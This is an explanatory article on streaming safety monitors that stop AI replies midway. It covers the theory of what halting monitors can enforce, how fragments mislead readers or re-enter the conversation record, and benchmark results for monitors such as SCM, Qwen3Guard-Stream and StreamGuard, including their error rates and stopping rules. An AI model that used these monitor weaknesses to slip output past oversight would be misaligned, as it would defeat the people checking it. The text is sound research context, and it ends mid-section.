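# What cutting off AI replies midstream does to honesty, coherence and later turns

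## How a streamed reply is checked, stopped and recorded

Large language models write the replies in AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these services stream replies, which means they send each reply to the reader piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Many also run a streaming monitor, a separate classifier that checks the reply as it grows and can stop it if the text seems to break the service's rules. In a cut, something outside the model ends the reply before the model has finished it. The partial output is whatever text or tool call exists at that moment. Services cut replies to keep harmful text from reaching people, but the partial output still affects the person who reads it, software that acts on it, the rest of the conversation and possibly the training of later models.

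### Tokens, and why services stream

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that a token is roughly four characters of English text, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how a model produces them. At each step, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(w<sub>i</sub> | w<sub><i</sub>), where w<sub>i</sub> is the next token and w<sub><i</sub> is all the text before it. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the text "So long and thanks for". After "all" is added, the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

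The model writes from left to right, so when a reply is cut off, the rest of it does not exist yet. (A reasoning model, which writes internal notes before it answers, may have a draft in those notes.) The model could have continued in many ways, some of which might have broken a rule, so there is no single answer to what it was about to write. A researcher can only have the model continue the same fragment many times and examine the results.

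Services stream replies to reduce waiting time. OpenAI's guide to streaming explains that without it, the service generates the whole output before sending any of it. Microsoft points out that streaming shortens the time to the first tokens, so that people can read along, but not the time needed to get all of them. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* calls streaming the single most effective way to make users wait less. However, people start reading, and may start acting, before anyone or anything has checked the whole reply.

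### One reply from first token to storage

When a user types a question into an application built on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, the application sends the question to Anthropic's servers and receives the reply as a stream of small messages. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* gives their order: an opening message with no content, the text in short pieces, a message with information about the whole reply, and a closing signal. The second-to-last message includes the stop reason, a field that records why the reply ended. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, this field is also in the opening message, where it is empty, and in none of the others. So the application can detect that a reply is unfinished only after it has received, and perhaps displayed, the whole fragment.

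Meanwhile the monitor is at work. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give a compact definition of what it does at step t of the reply:

(r<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) = f(x, y<sub><t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>)

Here x is the user's question, y<sub>t</sub> is the newest token and y<sub><t</sub> is the reply before it. The monitor f returns a judgement r<sub>t</sub>, either safe or unsafe, and an action a<sub>t</sub>, either continue or block. The reply ends at the first token judged unsafe.

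The formula uses nothing after y<sub>t</sub> because nothing after it exists yet. Wang and colleagues give the example of the phrase "how to overdose", where a monitor may block the reply at the word "overdose" even when the passage is about preventing one. This would be a false stop, which means cutting off a reply that broke no rule. OpenAI also warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate than whole ones. The moderation scores it offers alongside a reply arrive only once the full output is available, so they can't be used to stop a reply midway.

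The service can show each piece of text immediately, in which case a cut leaves readable text on the user's screen. It can hold text back until the monitor has checked it (buffering), which makes streaming slower. Or it can show the text and later remove or replace it (retraction), but fast readers will already have read it.

When the monitor stops a reply, the application receives the partial output with the stop reason "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a response in which the whole partial output is "Hello..". The response counts as a success, so a developer who watches only error rates will not notice the refusal.

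The word "refusal" is somewhat misleading here. When a model itself declines a request, it writes the refusal as ordinary text and finishes its turn. When a monitor stops a reply, a separate classifier ends it while the model is still answering. Yet Anthropic's list of stop reasons defines the value as "Claude declined to respond", and the sample explanation also refers to a declined request. If an application shows such wording below a partial answer, it wrongly suggests to users that the model chose not to answer. The stop can also come before the first token, leaving no partial answer to explain. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it, and describes how a second model, called a fallback model, can answer instead.

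### What the model has to go on next time

The last step is storage, which matters because the model has no memory of the cut. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the context (the text from which the model continues), not the model's weights (the numbers set by training). OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, somebody has to resend the earlier messages with the new one. This list of earlier messages is the conversation record.

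The application usually stores the conversation and sends it to the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with each request, and Google's *Manage application history* tells them to store the history and select the relevant part for each call. OpenAI and Anthropic can also keep the record on their own servers if the developer prefers. Either way, the model doesn't control what remains in the record after a cut. It receives the fragment if the application stored it, but sees no sign of the exchange if the application deleted it. A note such as "a safety filter stopped this reply" reaches the model only if a developer wrote code to add it. Anthropic adds that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so text under the model's name does not prove that the model wrote all, or even any, of it.

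A cut-off reply can also look finished when it is sent back to the model. The record is a list of messages, but the model can only continue one long sequence of tokens, so software called a chat template turns the list into a sequence. *Chat templates*, from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, describes this process. The template marks who is speaking and, in many formats, puts an end marker after each stored message. A model that finishes a reply normally produces such a marker itself, called the end-of-turn token. A model that is cut off does not, but the template has no information about the cut and adds the marker anyway. A reply that broke off at "The first thing to do is" then comes back to the model in the same form as a finished one.

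The software has a setting that leaves off the final marker, so the model continues the message instead of starting a new one. Developers use this for a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn that the model did not write, such as an opening bracket to get an answer in a fixed format. But the setting applies only to the last message, so once the user sends a new message after the cut, the fragment gets its marker like any other earlier message. (Closed services do not have to build their sequences this way.) Hugging Face recommends using the same template to prepare training data, so a fragment that gets into a training set can become an example of a reply that properly ends at the cut.

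### Other ways for a reply to end early

Monitors aren't the only cause of unfinished replies, and researchers and developers have documented at least one other cause better. Some software distinguishes between these causes. For example, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by calling other software), has separate stop reasons for a cancelled run, filtered content, a guardrail's intervention, a length limit and a streaming classifier's refusal.

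| Cause | What decides where the text ends | Sign for the application | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's stop | The classifier's judgement of the text | A stop reason such as "refusal" | Discard the fragment; change the request or use another model |
| Length limit | A token count set in advance, or a full context window (the most text the model can handle at once) | A stop reason such as "max_tokens" | Raise the limit or ask the model to continue |
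| User's interruption | The user's own decision | A value such as "cancelled", where the software has one | The user writes something else |
| Dropped connection | A network or server failure | An error, or no stop reason at all | Save the fragment and ask the model to continue |

The dropped connection is the hardest to spot. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, tells developers to check whether the stream ended without any finish reason, its name for the stop reason. If so, it suggests sending the model the original instruction and the interrupted output and asking for the rest. Atlassian has seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 either continue the text or explain that the earlier output had already done what the instruction asked. That explanation may mistake a fragment for a full reply, or it may be correct, since a fault can lose the closing signals of a reply whose text was complete. Anthropic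 recommends much the same remedy for its newer models, with a message stating that the previous response was interrupted. Its older models could take the fragment as a prefill and continue from it.

Findings about one of these causes apply only partly to another. They carry over best when the effect depends only on text being missing. A tool call cut in half is incomplete whatever stopped it, and how a model continues from a fragment depends little on what cut it off, as long as the record looks the same. Findings carry over less well when the effect depends on where the cut falls. A length limit cuts at a token count regardless of content, while a monitor cuts where the text has just turned sensitive, which may be right before the warning or correction. A study of length limits could therefore understate how often a monitor leaves a misleading fragment, or overstate it if monitors mostly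 catch replies that were going wrong anyway.

People's reactions carry over even less from one kind of cutoff to another. A user who pressed the stop button knows why the text ended, but one who sees a policy notice replace the reply may suspect they are being accused of something, and may be right. Asking again makes sense after a network fault, whereas Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal.

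### Honesty and coherence for the four parties

A cut reply is honest if the text and the signs around it give the party relying on them an accurate picture of the subject, of whether the reply is complete, and of who ended it. A fragment can fail this test even if nobody meant to deceive. The reply is coherent if its text holds together and fits with what comes before and after it.

Suppose a reply begins, "Many people believe that someone who has swallowed bleach should be made to vomit," and the monitor stops it before the next sentence, which would have said that this is dangerous. The user is left with a true, grammatical sentence that could get someone hurt. Its coherence makes the honesty problem worse, because a reply cut off in the middle of a word would at least look incomplete.

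The software that receives a reply may display text, file a report or run commands. It relies on the stop reason being accurate, and its code has to read that reason. Replies must meet a stricter standard of coherence for software than for people. A tool call with a missing bracket will not run, and a valid one that lacks the last of several steps may run and do the wrong thing.

On later turns, the third party is the model itself, and honesty can fail in two ways. The record can be misleading, for example if a fragment appears as a finished answer. The model can then give a false account of its earlier reply, such as a made-up reason for stopping. Coherence might also suffer if the new reply contradicts, ignores or repeats the fragment.

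In training data, the damage would be slower and harder to trace. Excluding cut-off replies or labeling them as fragments keeps the data honest. Otherwise, a later model may learn to end replies before making the point, or to stop when a topic is dangerous. Whether this happens, and how many fragments it would take, are empirical questions.

Few researchers have run experiments on replies that a monitor cut off, so much of the evidence is indirect. The most closely related sources are formal theory about monitors, tests of their accuracy, service documentation and user reports. Other studies cover neighbouring cases: how people judge withheld or interrupted answers, models given truncated reasoning or altered earlier turns, agent software that mishandles partial outputs, and training on truncated text.

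## What theory says a monitor that can only stop a reply can guarantee

Computer scientists were studying monitors that stop programs long before anyone attached one to a language model, and they have proved which rules such a monitor can enforce. Their proofs assume an ideal monitor that makes no errors, so they don't show how often real ones fail. But if a perfect monitor can't guarantee something by stopping a reply, a real classifier can't either.

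### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Fred Schneider's 2000 paper *Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files work this way. The monitor's decision can depend only on the steps so far and the step about to happen, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. The streaming monitor that Wang and colleagues define fits this description, since it judges a reply from the question and the text so far.

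Schneider treats a run of the program as a sequence of steps. In a reply, a step could be a token or a sentence. Write P(σ) for "the run σ obeys the rule". A halting monitor can enforce the rule only if three conditions hold:

1. P depends on each run by itself, not on a comparison with other runs.
2. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. Nothing that happens later repairs a violation.
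3. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i. Every violation happens at some definite point.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They state that some particular bad thing never happens, and "safety" here doesn't refer to whether a text is dangerous. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. After a read, the monitor terminates the program the first time it tries to send a message.

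Condition 2 matters most for cut replies. Suppose a run is acceptable as a whole, but its first half would be unacceptable alone. The monitor can't let the first half through, because the program might end before the second half. It would have to block the first half, which would also block the acceptable whole. So a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if every beginning of an acceptable run is also acceptable.

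Schneider illustrates this with a shop where a customer pays for a service. A monitor can make sure that the seller does nothing after the payment except provide the service, but it can't make sure that the seller provides it. The seller can take the money and do nothing, and halting the seller at that point wouldn't get the service provided.

Meeting the three conditions isn't always enough, because the monitor must also control the steps. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it because no monitor can stop time from passing. Schneider's monitor also inspects each step before it takes effect, which a streaming monitor can't do if the service displays text before the check finishes.

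### Which honesty rules survive a cut

"No banned string appears in the reply" is a safety property. Once the string has appeared, later text can't remove it, and if the whole reply doesn't contain it, no beginning of the reply does. A service can cut the reply anywhere without breaking this rule. (The rule may still be too weak. A monitor that stops a reply just before the last character of a password has enforced it perfectly.)

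"The reply as a whole does not mislead" isn't a safety property. A true reply can have a misleading beginning, as the one about swallowed bleach does, and condition 2 doesn't allow a whole reply to pass the test when its beginning fails.

A halting monitor could instead enforce the stricter rule that no beginning of the reply misleads. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but blocks some runs that the weaker rule allows. In the extreme case, the stricter rule allows no runs at all. For replies, the stricter rule would stop most answers that give a general rule first and an exception later, which is a common way to explain things.

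It makes more sense as advice on how the model should write. If a model puts the exception in the same sentence as the claim, few cuts can separate them. Developers could train for this, though replies that open with all their exceptions would be tiresome to read. Some texts also can't be written this way. A proof by contradiction, for example, has to begin with an assumption it later rejects.

Other kinds of dishonesty fail condition 1. Schneider's example of a rule that fails it concerns information leaks, because whether a program's output reveals a secret value depends on what the output would have been if the value had been different. Flattery is similar, since a model that agrees with a user's opinion may do so because the opinion is right or because it agrees with everybody. To find out, someone has to compare the reply with the one the model gives to a user who holds the opposite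 view. A monitor that reads only a single reply therefore can't guarantee the absence of flattery.

A streaming monitor could look ahead by having the model continue the fragment many times and estimating how likely it is that an exception is coming. Schneider's definition excludes monitors with such information, and the paper leaves open how much they could do. Forecasts might help a monitor choose a better place to stop, but they don't guarantee that even a very likely exception will appear, because something could end the reply first.

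### Monitors that can hold text back or add to it

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors modeled as abstract machines that read a program's actions one by one and can change the sequence before it reaches the outside world. Like Schneider's monitor, an edit automaton can terminate the program, but it can also suppress an action while the program continues or insert an action that the program did not take. Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce every safety property and some rules that are not safety properties.

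In the shop example, the edit automaton's extra power comes from being able to hold the payment back while the program carries on. It waits until the seller has provided the service, then releases both. If the seller never does, the payment never goes out, so an outside observer sees either the whole transaction or nothing. A halting monitor can't do this because it has to pass or block each step immediately.

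Schneider had already considered a monitor that notifies the program of a violation so that the program can try a different step. Such a monitor enforces no more rules than one that halts the program. A service could likewise block a sentence and have the model write another, but if the user has already seen a misleading "yes", replacing sentence 7 doesn't guarantee that the exception will ever come. The service therefore has to hold back the "yes" until the model has written the exception.

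Holding actions back means buffering the reply. The monitor keeps the text until everything so far could stand alone, releases it, and starts again. Every fragment a user can see has therefore passed the test. Some designs for language models give exact guarantees at this release boundary, for rules that software can check exactly. Software can't check exactly whether a text misleads, and edit automata don't help anyone recognise a misleading text. Buffering also adds delay, and some replies can't stand alone until they are finished, so the service would no longer be streaming them.

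Insertion helps in a simpler way. Suppose the monitor adds a note n whenever it stops a reply. The fragment τ then doesn't have to be acceptable by itself, as long as the fragment and the note together are, so the condition is P(τn) instead of P(τ). A service that writes "A safety filter stopped this reply before it was complete" under a fragment is using a small part of an edit automaton's power. How much it gains depends on what readers conclude from the note.

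### A medication answer that loses its exception

Suppose a user asks whether they can take paracetamol (acetaminophen) for a headache while using a cold remedy. The model's answer has ten sentences. Sentence 2 says yes, and the next seven cover doses and timing. Sentence 10 says not to take paracetamol if the cold remedy also contains it, because the two together can cause an overdose.

Assume that the monitor checks each sentence before the service displays it, and that it stops the reply at each sentence with the same chance p, whatever happened before. The user sees the "yes" if the first two sentences pass, which has a chance of (1 − p)². They see the exception if all ten pass, which has a chance of (1 − p)¹⁰. Anyone who sees the exception has also seen the "yes", so the chance of seeing the "yes" without the exception is the difference:

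(1 − p)² − (1 − p)¹⁰

With p = 0.01 this is 0.9801 − 0.9044, or about 7.6%. The monitor stops 9.6% of these replies in total, so about four out of five cuts leave the user with the "yes" but not the exception. When p is small, the risk is roughly 8p, because the exception comes eight sentences after the claim. If the exception came in sentence 3, the risk would be about 1%. If it were in the same sentence as the "yes", the risk would be zero, as long as the monitor passes or blocks whole sentences.

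The 1% is an assumption, and the independence is unrealistic because monitors react to content. In this reply, the alarming word, "overdose", is in the exception. The table compares the uniform case with two monitors that each have a 20% chance of stopping the reply at one sentence and a 0.1% chance at each of the others.

| Chance of stopping | Replies cut anywhere | "Yes" shown, exception lost |
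|---|---|---|
| 1% at every sentence | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| 20% at sentence 10, 0.1% at the others | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| 20% at sentence 1, 0.1% at the others | 20.7% | 0.6% |

The last two monitors cut the same share of replies, but one produces over thirty times as many misleading fragments as the other. The monitor that reacts to the topic rarely misleads, because it stops the reply before the user sees the "yes". The one that reacts to the warning shows the user the "yes" but removes the warning they needed. So to work out how often a monitor misleads people, one has to know where in the reply it stops, as well as how often it does so.

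Stops also cluster by subject. A monitor will hardly ever stop a reply about spreadsheets. Suppose nine tenths of all ten-sentence replies carry no risk of a stop, while the rest have a 10% chance at every sentence. The average is still 1% per sentence. If every reply had a claim in sentence 2 and an exception in sentence 10, the exception would be lost after the claim had appeared in 4.6% of replies, which is less than the simple formula gives. Among the sensitive tenth, the share would be 46%, and replies about medicines probably belong to that group.

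### Who misleads when someone else removes the exception

The "yes" in sentence 2 is correct for people whose cold remedy contains no paracetamol, but it can leave a user whose remedy does contain it with a false and dangerous belief. The philosopher Paul Grice explains how true words can do this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Conversation is normally cooperative, so listeners expect speakers to give as much information as its purpose requires, a rule Grice calls the maxim of quantity. In his example, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two. Listeners therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. A user who asks whether something is safe, and gets a "yes" with advice on doses, will conclude that no important exception applies to them.

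In an ordinary half-truth, the speaker exploits this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She answers that her former boyfriend has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary chose her answer to mislead, whereas nobody chose the medication fragment to mislead the user. The model wrote an answer containing everything the user needed, and a separate program removed part of it for other reasons.

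It is hard to call the result a lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a liar makes a statement that they believe to be false and intends the other person to believe it. The monitor makes no statement, and removing one doesn't count, since on this definition nobody can lie by omission. Deception is a wider category. People can deceive with true statements or by keeping silent, but on the traditional definition they still have to cause the false belief on purpose. A company that cuts a reply to prevent harm doesn't do that. What remains is "mislead", which some philosophers use for causing a false belief whether or not anyone intends it. The user has been misled, then, although nobody lied to them or deceived them. (The encyclopedia also lists philosophers who think people can deceive by accident, and they could use the stronger word.)

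When a cut-off reply misleads a reader, the company that runs the service seems most responsible. It decided to show text before the reply was complete, it installed the monitor, and it presents the fragment as the assistant's answer. The model doesn't seem responsible, because its full reply was fine and it had no control over the cut. Developers' honesty standards for their models don't settle much, since the model may have met all of them. Similarly, if a newspaper prints only the first half of a letter, readers who get the wrong idea should blame the newspaper, not the letter's writer. The company is more to blame once it knows that its cuts regularly remove warnings, even if it still doesn't want anyone to believe anything false.

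The company can fairly reply that a visible cut warns the reader. Grice distinguishes a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim, and so may mislead, from one who openly opts out of it, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature*, a teaching page, lists "I am not at liberty to say any more" among the phrases that do this. After such a phrase, listeners have no reason to assume they have heard everything they need. A notice under the fragment could have the same effect. If the user understands that the answer is incomplete and that the rest might have changed it, the service hasn't misled them.

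Much depends on the notice's wording, though. A person who opts out knows what they are keeping back and can add, "but check the label before you take both", while a standard notice is the same whatever is missing. The user, who asked a yes-or-no question and got a "yes", may not care that the service cut off further text. If the notice mentions a safety policy, they might even assume the missing part was dangerous, when it was the warning. Telling the user that the answer above may be missing exceptions would come much closer to what Grice has in mind.

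The notice comes after the "yes", and some users will have stopped reading by then. The notice also has to stay with the fragment. If the user copies only the answer into a message to a relative, or the application stores the text without the notice, the next reader sees what looks like a plain "yes".

### What anyone who uses unfinished output has to handle

Released text is final in the theory of monitors, but people who use that text in practice need a way to handle it if it turns out to be incomplete or wrong. Researchers who build spoken dialogue systems met this problem years ago, because a speech recogniser produces guesses while the person is still talking.

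*A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes an incremental dialogue system as a network of modules that pass each other small pieces of information, called incremental units. A unit might be one recognised word. In the paper's example, the recogniser outputs "four", and a moment later the sound makes "forty" more likely. The system then has to withdraw "four" as well as send "forty", because the next module may already have started work on "four".

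*Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (Kennington, Lison and Schlangen, 2025) describes three operations in the model. A module can add a unit, which makes the unit available but provisional, revoke a unit that turned out to be wrong, or commit to a unit, which guarantees that the module will never revoke it. The software toolkit retico-core, which is based on the model, has message types with the same names.

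Each unit also lists the earlier units a module used to build it, in what Schlangen and Skantze call the "grounded in" field. When a module revokes a unit, the modules that used it revoke everything they built on it, so the correction spreads through the system. A system that waits for complete input is a special case in which every unit is complete and committed from the start.

A system can respond faster if it works with provisional units. Schlangen and Skantze built a system for dictating numbers in which the recogniser commits to its words only after two seconds of silence, but the other modules use them right away. It can respond in about 200 milliseconds at suitable moments, while systems that wait for a pause typically take at least 750 milliseconds.

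In these terms, each piece of a streamed reply is an add, and a stop reason that reports a normal ending works as a commit. When a reply is cut off, the earlier pieces have been neither committed nor revoked. Software that treats the last piece as final supplies a commit that the service never sent. Anthropic's advice to discard the partial output amounts to revoking all of it, which works only if the software has kept track of what it built on the text. Suppose a health app reads sentence 2 of the medication answer and sets a reminder to take paracetamol at eight o'clock. Deleting the text won't stop the reminder unless the app recorded where the reminder came from.

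The software around the model has to revoke the text, because the model can't. Kennington and colleagues point out that language models are monotonic, meaning they add to their output and can't go back to change it. A model can write "Correction: check the label first," but this only adds to the earlier text, and after a cut the model can't add even that.

Sometimes a dialogue system has already acted where the user could see it, and it is too late to withdraw the action. Buß and Schlangen (2011), in *DIUM*, consider having the system wait longer before acting. They cite earlier work in which avoiding most revisions of recognised speech required a delay of about 800 milliseconds, which would make the system slower than one that just waits for a pause. They add that no delay is long enough in principle, because there is no limit to how much later speech might be needed to settle what earlier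 speech meant. Buffering part of a reply has the same weakness, because the exception to a "yes" can come in sentence 10 or sentence 40. Only a service that holds the whole reply can be sure of catching it.

A system can also undo its action without comment. Buß and Schlangen had done this in an earlier system that mostly highlighted areas on a screen. If the user noticed the action and mentions it later, the system has no record of it. A service takes the same risk when it removes a fragment of a reply from the conversation record after the user has read it.

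Buß and Schlangen prefer that the system record the conflict and then decide whether to mention it. In their example, a travel system recognises "from Hamburg" and highlights Hamburg on the screen, but the recogniser then revokes the word. The system finds that it has already acted on the word, so it removes the highlight and apologises. They built this into a small working system but left open which kind of correction works best. The health app would need to do something similar if the cut came after eight o'clock. Deleting the reminder would no longer be enough, so the app would have to tell the user that the "yes" was part of an unfinished answer and that they should check the cold remedy's label before taking any more.

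## Tests of streaming monitors: where the cut falls and how often it is wrong

Real monitors miss some harmful replies and stop some harmless ones, unlike the ideal monitors in the theory. Researchers have measured both errors, mostly by feeding finished replies to a monitor one token at a time and recording whether and where it would have stopped each one.

### Why a fragment is harder to judge than a whole reply

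A streaming monitor has to classify a reply that may have only reached "how to overdose", without the rest of the sentence that someone reading the whole reply would see.

A streaming monitor also has to decide many times during a reply. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a 500-token reply is 1 − 0.9999<sup>500</sup>, or about 4.9%. Real mistakes cluster, which lowers the figure, but an error rate that looks negligible per token can still be high per reply.

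Some developers take a classifier trained on complete texts and run it on a reply that is still being generated, as if the reply were complete. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects accuracy. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, to recognise harmful replies from complete texts, then tested them on fragments. They also built a monitor designed for fragments, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). The table shows the share of harmless replies that each monitor wrongly flagged.

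| Model size (parameters) | Complete-text classifier on whole replies | Same classifier on fragments | SCM on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The largest classifier wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless replies when it read them as fragments. It also caught more of the harmful ones (98.4%, up from 92.3%), so it had become too quick to flag replies. One likely reason is that it had learned what complete harmless replies look like, and fragments can look quite different. The errors would probably have been worse if it had stopped at the first flagged token. Li and colleagues let each monitor wait for up to ten flagged tokens, using the number that had worked best for it on separate data.

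### How the Streaming Content Monitor learns where to stop

To train a monitor that judges partial replies, Li and colleagues needed examples that show where in a reply the harm is. Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 prompt-reply pairs, and 12,837 of the replies are harmful. Many of the replies came from WildGuard, an existing collection of replies by nine models. A model without safety restrictions wrote additional harmful replies.

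Each reply has one label for the whole and one for each word. For the word labels, a language model first judged every sentence. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful, leaving out words such as "of". Li and colleagues settled on this crude rule after two other methods gave unusable results. They had compared the probabilities that a restricted and an unrestricted version of the same model gave each word, and they had asked a strong model to point out the harmful words. Under their rule, about a third of the words in harmful replies count as harmful, spread fairly evenly from beginning to end.

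The false-stop rates in the table may be too low for replies on sensitive subjects because of how Li and colleagues filtered their dataset. They kept a harmless reply only if the language model had judged every sentence in it harmless. This filter could remove replies that state a dangerous belief and then refute it, which a streaming monitor is especially likely to stop by mistake. The number of harmless replies fell from 29,564 to 16,245, and this filter probably explains much of the drop.

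SCM reads the prompt and the reply so far, and gives each new token a score for how harmful it is. During training, another component scores the whole reply. The training minimises a combined error:

L = α·L<sub>tok</sub> + (1 − α)·L<sub>hol</sub> + β·L<sub>logic</sub>

L<sub>tok</sub> is the error in the token scores, L<sub>hol</sub> is the error in the score for the whole reply, and α and β set how much each part counts. L<sub>logic</sub> penalises the contradiction of calling a reply harmful but none of its tokens harmful. It equals −log(1 − c<sub>hol</sub> + c<sub>hol</sub>·c<sub>tok</sub>), where c<sub>hol</sub> is the score for the whole reply and c<sub>tok</sub> is the highest token score. If c<sub>hol</sub> is 0.9 and c<sub>tok</sub> is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If both are 0.9, it is 0.09. Training with this penalty makes the token scores reflect how replies tend to end. The finished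 monitor never sees the end of a reply and does not include the component that scores whole replies.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues also trained the monitor without L<sub>logic</sub>. The largest model then stopped fewer harmless replies (0.7% instead of 2.3%) but missed more harmful ones (7.6% instead of 2.8%).

The stopping rule counts flagged tokens. If c<sub>j</sub> is the score of token j and θ is the threshold for a flag, the monitor stops the reply at the first token i for which

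(number of tokens j ≤ i with c<sub>j</sub> ≥ θ) ≥ k

When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, the share of flagged replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service. The count of flags never resets, so a long harmless reply has more chances than a short one to collect k wrong flags.

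SCM stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The average cut came after 18% of the reply. The prompt may partly explain this speed. Almost all the harmful replies in FineHarm (12,677 of 12,837) answered a harmful prompt, compared with 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones, so the prompt is strong evidence of whether the reply will be harmful before it begins. SCM might need more of the reply when the prompt looks harmless.

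SCM stops mostly at nouns and verbs, but it also reacts to conjunctions. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a reply warns that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then gives a step-by-step guide after "However". A cut at that word would keep the warning and remove the guide. But "however" can also introduce the exception in a harmless answer, such as the one about paracetamol, and a false stop there would remove that exception.

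### Detecting a violation or forecasting one

SCM learned from words inside harmful sentences, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from Alibaba's Qwen team, learned to find the point at which a reply has become unsafe. To label this point in the training data, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) cut each unsafe reply after every token and had several models continue each fragment many times. If at least 85% of the completed replies were unsafe or borderline, the fragment's last token became a candidate. But models sometimes write harmful text after a harmless beginning, so a large model also had to judge the fragment unsafe without guessing what came next. The first token to pass both checks marks the boundary, and everything after it counts as unsafe too. This matches Schneider's condition that nothing later in a run repairs a violation.

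The monitor flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row. It scored about two points lower on average than a version that reads the whole reply, measured by F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed unsafe replies and false alarms. To test its timing, Zhao and colleagues used 813 unsafe replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence rather than the first unsafe token, because annotators seldom agree on an exact token. In 86% of these replies, the monitor's first flag fell within the marked sentence. Replies that included the model's reasoning notes were harder, and the monitor detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

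StreamGuard flags a fragment that is likely to lead to harm, even if it contains none yet. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example of a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A monitor like Qwen3Guard-Stream may still find nothing unsafe in those words, whereas StreamGuard should give them a high score. To train it, Kavumba and colleagues had four models continue each fragment four times, and a classifier rated the completed replies. The target score for a fragment y<sub>≤t</sub> is the average rating:

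v<sub>t</sub> = (1/M) · Σ<sub>m</sub> O(x, y<sub>≤t</sub> + continuation m)

Here x is the prompt, O is the classifier's rating between 0 and 1, and M is the number of continuations, in this case 16.

Kavumba and colleagues tested both monitors on the same 813 unsafe replies. They counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. To measure false stops, they used harmless replies that share many words with unsafe requests. They also tried training StreamGuard on the worst or the mildest continuation instead of the average. All the monitors in the table have about 8 billion parameters.

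| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict mode) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average continuation | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, mildest continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Forecasting did better here, but not at every size. A 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 6.0% of the harmless replies, while a slightly larger Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.9%. The timing figures are weak evidence of how well a monitor finds the point where a long answer turns bad partway through, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the replies, as Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote.

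A forecast is also hard to check once the service has acted on it. If StreamGuard stops a reply before anything harmful appears, the fragment breaks no rule, and the predicted harmful ending was never generated.

FreoStream, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses a forecast to prevent false stops. When its base monitor flags a token, a second check predicts how the reply will probably continue and reasons about the text and the prediction together. FreoStream stops the reply only if this check also flags it. Wang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and GPT-5 judged which ones the system had wrongly refused. The average rate of wrong refusals fell from 28.4% with the base monitor alone, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, to 7.2% with FreoStream. With replies by DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. Without the forecasting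 check, the rates were as high as before, so the check explains nearly all of the improvement.

The forecasting check also affects where the cut falls, because the model keeps writing while the check runs. The reply can therefore end well after the token that triggered the alarm, and the user sees the extra text unless the service holds it back. Monitors that don't reason are much faster. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the model took to write its next token.

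### How readily a monitor should stop

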